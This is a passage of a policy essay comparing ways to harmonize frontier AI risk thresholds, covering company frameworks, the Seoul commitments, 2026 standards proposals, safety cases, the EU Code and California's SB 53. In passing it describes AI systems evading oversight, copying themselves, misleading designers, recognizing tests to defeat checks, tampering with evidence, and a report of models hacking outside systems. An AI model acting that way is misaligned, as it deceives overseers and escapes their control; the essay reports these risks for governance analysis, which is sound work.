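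They also measure the help against different baselines. In May 2025, OpenAI used the tools of 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon and Meta used whatever research and tools were available at the time. The choice matters more as public models improve, because a new model could be far more helpful than anything from 2021 but barely more helpful than its free competitors. A fixed year shows how much absolute ability has grown, but the Forum thinks it may be too inflexible over the long term.

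A single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed the threshold, so companies combine several. The Forum could not specify which combination is enough. Its members fully agreed only that it is important to measure help to low-skilled people. Some also had thresholds for help to trained scientists, and some considered whether a person could carry out the work reliably in a real laboratory.

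Developers also disagree on how much harm counts. The Frontier Model Forum describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, roughly a tenth of the figure in OpenAI's framework, and notes that developers have no standard number. For comparison, it cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

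The most important disagreement is over what a company should do when its competitors are careless. It can hold to a fixed standard or consider only the marginal risk its own model adds. The Forum warns that judging models by marginal risk can lead to "risk creep." If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of making a weapon by two percentage points over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the ten together would raise it by twenty. A fixed standard avoids this but may leave the careful company behind its competitors, and the Forum suggests that developers might be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international standards.

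This is a good argument for a common scale, and it comes from the companies' own experience. A shared standard that everyone followed would remove the main reason for making exceptions. The Forum suggests that, in the meantime, developers could commit to being at least as strict as the current norm and share enough about their safeguards for others to know what that norm is.

Using the companies' frameworks to build the scale doesn't mean that companies should decide how much risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers can explain their thresholds, but that weighing the benefits of AI against its dangers requires public debate and institutions that represent more than the companies. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* sets out plans for standardized evaluation protocols, reporting requirements and measures of capability. The most recent publication it lists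 is the June 2025 taxonomy, which predates the frameworks Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use.

### The Seoul commitments and METR's count

The shared form has spread beyond the Forum's members to other signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from the Seoul summit of May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They were to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

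The commitments contain no threshold that all signatories share. A company may define its own in terms of capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. Each company therefore commits to having some kind of scale but chooses the steps on it.

The original signatories were due to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months later, only twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked which of nine elements each of those frameworks contained.

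| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
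| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | None |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, accountability and updates, but some of their frameworks have gaps where a common scale would need the most detail. Three have no capability thresholds to merge, and five do not commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities. Without that commitment, a company can conclude that its model is below a threshold only because its testers did not try very hard.

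The companies' frameworks cover many of the same dangers. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, ten name cyberattacks, and six name automated AI research. A common scale for biology would therefore start with far more companies than one for automated research, even though OpenAI is now most eager for international standards on automated research.

METR's count covers what the companies wrote, not whether they followed it, and it predates the 2026 rewrites. For example, METR counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two months later. So the count supports the fairly modest claim that most of the signatories' policies took on a recognizable common form within nineteen months of a voluntary promise with no penalty attached. Lawmakers in several places have since built on that form. However,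 eight of the twenty signatories published no framework, and none adopted a shared threshold.

### The standards efforts of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the heads of all three companies called for an institution that could go further. Over five weeks, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI (Constantin, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, July 2026). All three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body, under American leadership, to set standards, certify that companies met them and restrict access to models that were too dangerous.

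The three disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. But they agreed on who should write the standards. A body that restricts access to dangerous models needs a definition of "too dangerous," and writing it would be that body's job.

By September the companies were planning such a body themselves. The news site The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they modeled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority's standards would cover pre-release testing, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Testing standards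 could help companies judge a model more similarly, but the reported plan does not include shared tiers, and nobody has said how the authority would enforce its rules.

On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026). Lehane also wanted countries to adopt compatible ways of measuring capabilities and of deciding when development should slow or stop. Under this plan, governments would set the "shared safety bars" themselves.

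On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements, common protocols for reporting incidents, and a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the company asked the United States to lead and gave particular attention to AI that improves itself. Common measurements would not settle where each tier should begin. But if companies measured the same things in the same way, officials could at least compare the companies' thresholds, which they cannot reliably do now from the companies' reports.

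The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and the Linux Foundation hosts, works on a later step. It plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria that an outside assessor can check. If it succeeds, an auditor in one country could rely on an assessment from another without repeating the work. Appia could write such criteria for shared tiers if they existed, but OpenAI describes its task as writing criteria for standards that others set.

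OpenAI has also said that a report on a frontier evaluation should disclose which system the evaluators tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they had, and how they checked the results. These disclosures would help a treaty body tell whether two companies disagreed about a model's abilities or had merely tested different versions of it.

The only one of these efforts to produce a signed agreement was a White House pact of September 29. President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it under another name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.)

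*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a pact with four layers. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outsider should check them again, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. None of these layers sets a capability level at which the controls must tighten, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each comply while keeping their own thresholds.

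The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings are the part of the pact most likely to lead to shared tiers, but the signatories did not promise that they would. The pact is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says it mentions possible future laws only vaguely, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomes the pact as a path toward self-regulation but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

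### A limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI later proposed something closer to a scale. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on November 30, argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), gives more detail. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model.

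To judge when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and, before seeing each token, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a passage of N tokens

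perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Better models have lower scores, so a tier would begin when a model's perplexity fell below some agreed number.

Perplexity would suit a treaty in some ways because it is a single number that any developer can calculate with little computation, without a panel of experts to decide whether a model's help was "meaningful." For a fair comparison, states would still have to agree on a common unit, such as the character, because companies divide text into tokens differently and longer tokens are harder to predict. They would also have to agree on one set of passages for testing every model, and none of those passages could have appeared in the models' training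 data.

Even a well-designed perplexity test would measure something different from the companies' frameworks. A model's perplexity on general text does not show whether it is better at biology or at breaking into computers, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds apply to each domain separately. Perplexity is easy to measure but only loosely connected to any particular harm, so it would work more like the compute thresholds that the Forum recommends only as a first filter. The proposal offers a measure and a process for agreeing on tiers, but it does not yet set a number for any tier or settle how a developer would pass the check.

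Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long projects without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could therefore keep adding dangerous abilities without changing its model's perplexity.

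Kaplan's essay also gives evidence against the obvious alternative, sorting models by training compute alone. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A treaty that drew its line at 10²⁶ operations would have placed some of the year's most capable models below it.

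The exchange is nevertheless some of the best evidence for starting with the companies. Within four days, two rivals had published figures on the same measure, and one had identified flaws that diplomats might not have noticed until after they had signed an agreement. It is also a reason for caution, because the companies have not agreed on what a general scale should measure, let alone where one level should end and the next begin.

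### Competition law, self-interest and an American membership

American antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar rule. Trade bodies may write safety standards, as they do in many industries, but a concern for safety doesn't automatically excuse an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The Court rejected the society's defense that price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

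The antitrust risk depends on what the companies want to harmonize. A shared test or a shared definition of a biological threshold restricts nobody's products, but a joint promise to hold back every model above a certain tier would look much more like an agreement to restrict supply. The companies could therefore probably write definitions and tests on their own, but they would be safer with a law behind them before they agreed on duties. This limits what industry can do alone, but it isn't an argument against building the definitions from industry practice.

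The objection about self-interest is harder to answer. A company that helps define a dangerous tier has reason to place it just above its own best model, or to word it so vaguely that the company can decide the hard cases itself. Lehane concedes that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and wants democratically accountable standards instead. Others doubt that voluntary rules will survive commercial pressure. On the day of the White House pact, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in response to the pact that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the danger.

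The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, and American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. According to Stan, the AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies would now be copying FINRA's functions without the government powers that support it, so a company that disliked a tier could presumably leave.

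Supporters of the industry route can reply that using the companies' definitions doesn't require trusting the companies to apply them. Developers would supply the scenarios, the wording and the tests, while others would set the thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them. This division of labor fits the Forum's own view that the public must decide how much risk is acceptable. The reply is persuasive, but it concedes a lot, because the frameworks would then provide only the starting material for a scale that somebody else has to finish.

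The membership of these bodies poses a different problem for a treaty. The six companies that signed the White House pact are all American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), and so were all six members of the Forum in mid-2025. METR's twelve include Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Cohere from Canada, but no Chinese company, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments. OpenAI's request that the United States lead would make it even easier for other governments to regard the resulting tiers as an American industrial standard.

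Definitions can sometimes gain wider acceptance than the institutions that wrote them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that governments generally acknowledge the dangers in the companies' frameworks, and that international law already covers some of them. A Chinese official, for example, can agree with OpenAI that a model should not help a novice make a biological weapon, whatever they think of the company.

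But the companies' best argument was that some safeguards fail unless everyone adopts them, and that applies to other developers too. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If the developers of those models have no part in writing the tiers and no duty to follow them, an attacker can use those models, however carefully the American companies have harmonized their own.

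## The case for judging safety arguments instead of fixed tiers

Merging the companies' levels makes sense only if levels are worth keeping. Anthropic published the first set in 2023 and stopped extending it in February 2026. It now recommends that developers of dangerous models make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and that outsiders judge whether it is good enough. If that is the better approach, states should agree on how to judge these arguments, and a common scale of tiers would at most support that.

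### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed levels

In 2023 Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely unspecified, hoping to define them once the dangers were clearer. It also hoped its thresholds would build agreement outside the company. If a model could help someone produce a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would take the evidence to other companies and governments and urge them to act too.

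That mostly did not happen, as Anthropic explained when it announced the new policy. Its models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, they passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, which left the risk neither clearly low nor clearly high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the risk remained unclear, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

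Fixed lists also caused trouble. Anthropic now calls a specific list of controls for future levels "overly rigid". In October 2024 it had already stopped naming tests in advance, because predefined tests could miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In the same revision, it downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running on their own, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first described called for ASL-3. In 2025 it dropped its promise to have tests ready for the next level by the time its models reached the current one, saying that thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. A company can correct such mistakes at a board meeting, but states would have to amend a treaty's schedule, and some might object.

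Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone. RAND describes its level 5 security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but thought that would defeat their purpose. A company that doubts it can achieve level 5 security alone has good reason not to promise it, but this shouldn't deter states from adopting tiers, since a treaty could supply the cooperation that Anthropic lacked.

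The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund list this among the company's justifications for the change in their assessment of the new policy, published with the research organization GovAI. Anthropic did declare its automated-research threshold met in November, when doing so no longer committed it to a pause. That fits the explanation, although a single case is weak evidence. A treaty that attached heavy duties to each tier would recreate the incentive for developers, and also for governments protecting a national champion.

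### Claim, argument, evidence and reviewer

A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a model will not make a certain kind of attack significantly more likely. The developer breaks this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why the main claim follows if they are all true. A reviewer then looks for weak evidence, missing steps and dangers the developer overlooked. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write such cases for their regulators.

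For a model that could help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the developer argue that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer might claim that its filters block dangerous requests and are hard to get around for long, that the weights are hard to steal, and that nobody can reach the model without passing through the filters. As evidence, it could offer the results of searches for jailbreaks, records of how quickly staff fixed each flaw, and an audit of every way to access the model. If any of these supporting claims is false, the conclusion about catastrophic risk no longer follows.

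The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback for eleven months, between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs. Anthropic later had a Claude model screen the transcripts. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged as high risk, all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

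Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider these platforms. In August the company changed its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Because it had written out its argument, it could identify what was missing and revise the conclusion. But a reviewer who had only the February text would have had little chance of noticing a route it left out. Fixed levels did no better. The old policy was still in force for about nine of the eleven months, and during that time Anthropic was reporting that it had ASL-3 safeguards in place.

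Safety cases have a clearer advantage when models change. For sabotage by an AI system, Anthropic expects that an early case could be simple and rest mostly on what the model cannot do. As models improve, the developer would need to add monitoring, limits on the models' access, and evidence that they do not tend to deceive people. Once AI does much of the research behind the assessment, the developer would also have to consider whether the model had tampered with the evidence. A safety case can keep the same claim as it becomes harder to prove, but the drafters of a tier list would have to anticipate each stage before anyone had seen the models.

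Combining evidence is difficult, however, because a reviewer has to judge how the pieces depend on one another as well as how strong each one is. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. It relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Suppose each of these four checks had a one-in-four chance of missing the problem. If they failed independently, all four would miss it only once in 256 times. If one weakness, such as a model's ability to recognize tests, caused them all to fail together, they would miss it one time in four.

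### Safety cases under an international body

Anthropic wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. Otherwise, a developer could take a weak safety case to the most lenient country.

Anthropic's own rules for outside review could serve as a model for an international version, which the company does not describe in detail. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can give misleading results, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic asks them to respond within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They then publish their findings without confidential details.

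Under a treaty, states would first agree on the claims that developers must support and on what counts as good evidence. A developer would submit its case to approved reviewers, and the other members would accept the result or challenge it through an agreed procedure. In its policy framework for the United States, Anthropic (2026) mentions that the federal government could license evaluators, and treaty members could license reviewers jointly. They would also need to give someone the power to reject a case, a power that Anthropic's reviewers do not have.

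Secrecy would be a serious obstacle. Anthropic lets reviewers see everything except what it must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. That exception may cover very little when the reviewer is American, but export controls and national security rules could keep a Chinese reviewer from seeing much of the evidence about an American model. States might have to let each country's reviewers examine its own developers, with foreign reviewers checking only the methods they used. States would then be trusting one another's reviewers, much as a system of tiers would require them to trust one another's tests.

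### Whether reviewers would agree

METR's (2026) review of part of Anthropic's February report gives some idea of what a shared standard of evidence might contain. In that part, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse answer choices and the way Anthropic framed it, and noted that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate estimates from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

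METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found the support for the conclusion inadequate, even after allowing for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. States would therefore have to decide whether they wanted a body to rule on the document, which it would have rejected in this case, or on the model, which it would have let through.

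Many of METR's objections could become general rules, such as a minimum sample size or a requirement to report missing answers. Such rules would not settle disagreements about the assumptions behind an assessment. For example, some assessments of biological risk assume that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, or practical skill that people cannot easily learn from written instructions. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that these assessments may create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. A reviewer who shared the paper's view would reject a safety case that another reviewer found convincing.

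Numerical risk estimates do not always bring reviewers closer to agreement. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines Anthropic's estimate of the risk from new biological and chemical weapons. The company put the chance that a given group would try to develop one at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplied together, these ranges span a factor of 400, as do the overall estimates Mowshowitz reports, which run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz considers even the high figure too low. Because Anthropic had set out its steps, he could say which of them seemed wrong, which is hard to do with a tier alone. But a lenient reviewer and a strict one could still reach opposite verdicts using Anthropic's own range.

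Anthropic concedes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It also acknowledges that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for this kind of review. Reviewers would have a lot to read. Mowshowitz puts the August report at 186 pages, and Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. If twelve developers did the same, reviewers would receive 24 to 48 reports a year. They would also have to work fast. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor the review covered.

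### Who has to make an argument

Safety cases still require thresholds, because somebody must decide which developers have to write them, and Anthropic wants to spare smaller companies unnecessary work. Anthropic's policy also uses thresholds to determine which arguments it recommends and when outside review becomes mandatory. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in companies, as well as speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Lawmakers would have to define the maximum speed to enforce those limits.

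A threshold that only determines who must make a safety argument can be cruder than one that determines what a developer may release. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold loses time on paperwork, but a dangerous model below it gets no review, so states would have reason to set the threshold low. Such thresholds would form a weaker common scale, perhaps with a single step in each domain, which would be easier to negotiate than a series of tiers with different duties.

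### What outsiders lost

Under the old policy, an outsider could at least ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the promised safeguards were in place. Mowshowitz wants companies to honor thresholds as they wrote them, even when they think a crossing should not count, because people in a rush to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. A safety case gives them more room to make exceptions. Anthropic decides what to argue, and it is harder to hold a company to a long document with many qualified claims than to one sentence of the form "if X, then Y".

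Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but a report that admitted high risk and still defended the release would draw less of both. They also feared that other companies would copy the looser commitments without the new reports. Outside review was required only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework".

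They became more positive about the change after studying it further. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They preferred that the company say honestly what it would do rather than make a promise it would not keep. They valued the risk reports because these cover internal models and explain why Anthropic goes ahead, which no other frontier company then did in a structured way. They also welcomed the company's public list of safety goals. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for those goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. In their view, whether the change did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded.

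Events since then support both sides of that assessment. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological safeguards, and METR has published critical reviews. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported, although no fixed level required it to. But outsiders could not have pointed to a rule to demand that pause. They can check some of Anthropic's safety goals against published deadlines, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has met them. For example, when Anthropic announced in October that its automated tool for finding jailbreaks had matched the participants in its reward program, it was relying on its own comparison.

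### Evidence that would favor each approach

States could compare the two approaches by giving the same safety case to review teams in several countries and asking other teams to place the same model on a draft scale. If the safety case reviewers agreed more often than the teams using the scale, that would favor harmonizing standards of evidence. If the reviewers split along national lines while the other teams mostly chose the same tier, fixed tiers would be the safer basis for a treaty.

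Safety cases would look better if most serious failures came from dangers that no list had anticipated, provided that reviewers caught them in time, while tiers would look better if developers repeatedly argued their way past clear warnings. The contractor platforms fit neither description. Anthropic had written down the right safeguard but hadn't noticed that it was switched off, which only someone who inspected the running systems could have found.

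The strongest evidence that safety cases can constrain a company without fixed tiers would come from a developer that wanted to release a profitable model but held it back because outside reviewers found its safety case inadequate. METR's review of the February report did not test this, because METR criticized the argument but agreed that the risk was very low.

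## The case for tiers set by governments

People who want governments to define AI capability tiers would have developers supply test results and technical advice. Public authorities would decide how much danger is too much, because an engineered pathogen would also kill people who had never used the model that helped to make it. Drug regulation works similarly, in that a company runs its own trials and knows more about its product than anyone else, but a regulator decides whether the benefits justify the side effects.

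The developers accept much of this. Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that democratic governments should make the critical decisions about AI, starting with frontier safety, instead of leaving them solely to the companies. But since 2024 governments have mostly named the dangers and, in some places, quantified the harm, while leaving the capability tiers almost entirely to the developers.

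### The Seoul promise and what followed

On May 22, 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They accepted a role in identifying the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks without mitigation, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. Sixteen companies had promised to set their own thresholds the day before. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together to identify where risks become severe.

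The ministers described two kinds of dangerous ability. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not list cyberattacks. They also wanted assessments to consider a model's safeguards, its likely misuse, the setting in which people use it and how many people it reaches, as well as its capability. A threshold that depended on all of these would classify the circumstances of a model's use as well as the model itself.

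Most of the work that followed was consultation. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, asked the public in *Seeking your views* whether thresholds based on computing power were appropriate, what other kinds might be useful, and what should happen to a system that crossed one. It also surveyed 166 experts between August and October 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the results and still describes it as unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

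Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* urged the countries attending to take the first joint steps toward standardized international thresholds. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought experts together at the summit to discuss what thresholds could do. But the leaders' closing declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain, which had both endorsed the Seoul statement, did not sign the declaration.

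The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Five months later, Lehane still described world leaders as beginning to discuss international standards. The heads of leading AI companies had recently raised the subject at a G7 meeting that also included Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. Altman then proposed a forum, led by the United States, that would set standards and make AI technology available to the countries and companies that followed its rules. Access to the technology would give governments a reason to accept common tiers, although they might also see the offer as a threat to withhold it if they refused.

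The Seoul statement is good evidence that a varied group of states can agree that thresholds are needed, and on some of the dangers. But the Paris deadline passed without an agreed threshold, so the statement gives little reason to think they can agree on where to set one. China also did not join the agreement, though it took part in the ministerial meeting, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported.

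### China's framework and the calls for red lines

In September 2025 a Chinese national standards committee under the country's internet regulator published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, not law. It covers several dangers that also appear in Western frameworks, including help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. It proposes grading risk by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely it is used.

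A grade of this kind is closer to the contextual assessment that ministers described in Seoul than to OpenAI's High and Critical levels. A Chinese official and an American one could therefore agree that a model had dangerous knowledge of pathogens and still grade it differently, because the Chinese grade would also depend on where people used the model.

Other proposals set red lines instead of grading capabilities. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists drew up five red lines in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to increase its own power unduly. None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses. None should be able to consistently mislead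 its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026.

A red line is a scale with one step and one duty, to stay below it. States would have far less to negotiate than with several tiers, each with its own safeguards. The participation of Chinese scientists also shows that American companies are not alone in listing these dangers. But a ban on an ability would also apply to developers that have it under control. If governments had adopted the cyber red line as the scientists worded it, they would probably have had to forbid GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released with stronger protections. Some supporters of red lines would consider that the right result, but states that want to use such models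 for defense would be less likely to sign.

### How the EU Code handles tiers

The European Union has gone furthest toward writing tiers into regulation. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to meet them. Companies that sign it must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

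For each of the four, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It must also justify its claim that using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability or users get around its protections. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it fixes the problem, and it may have to restrict or recall a model that is already on sale.

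AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies must therefore decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, when they might otherwise have used their discretion close to a launch. But each company still chooses where its tiers begin. In the template in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for example, a model reaches the cyber tier when it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company would need security at RAND's level 3 before developing such a model. METR notes that the Code prescribes neither the definition nor the safeguards. Another company could set the threshold at forty hours, and its tier would still be measurable and describe a capability. European officials could object that the tier was not "appropriate", but they would have to argue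 the point with each company separately.

Signatories to the Code must protect their models from, among others, "non-state external threats", which the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines in some detail. These attackers have roughly the ability of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, and they spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have substantial tools for attacking computers but no access to the target. Regulators could describe the person whom a dangerous model helps in the same way. Developers differ on what "novice" means, so a biology tier could instead specify a person's training, budget and time. The tests would be no easier to run, but companies would at least be testing for the same thing.

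### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

American states began by specifying how large a harm must be. California's law, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

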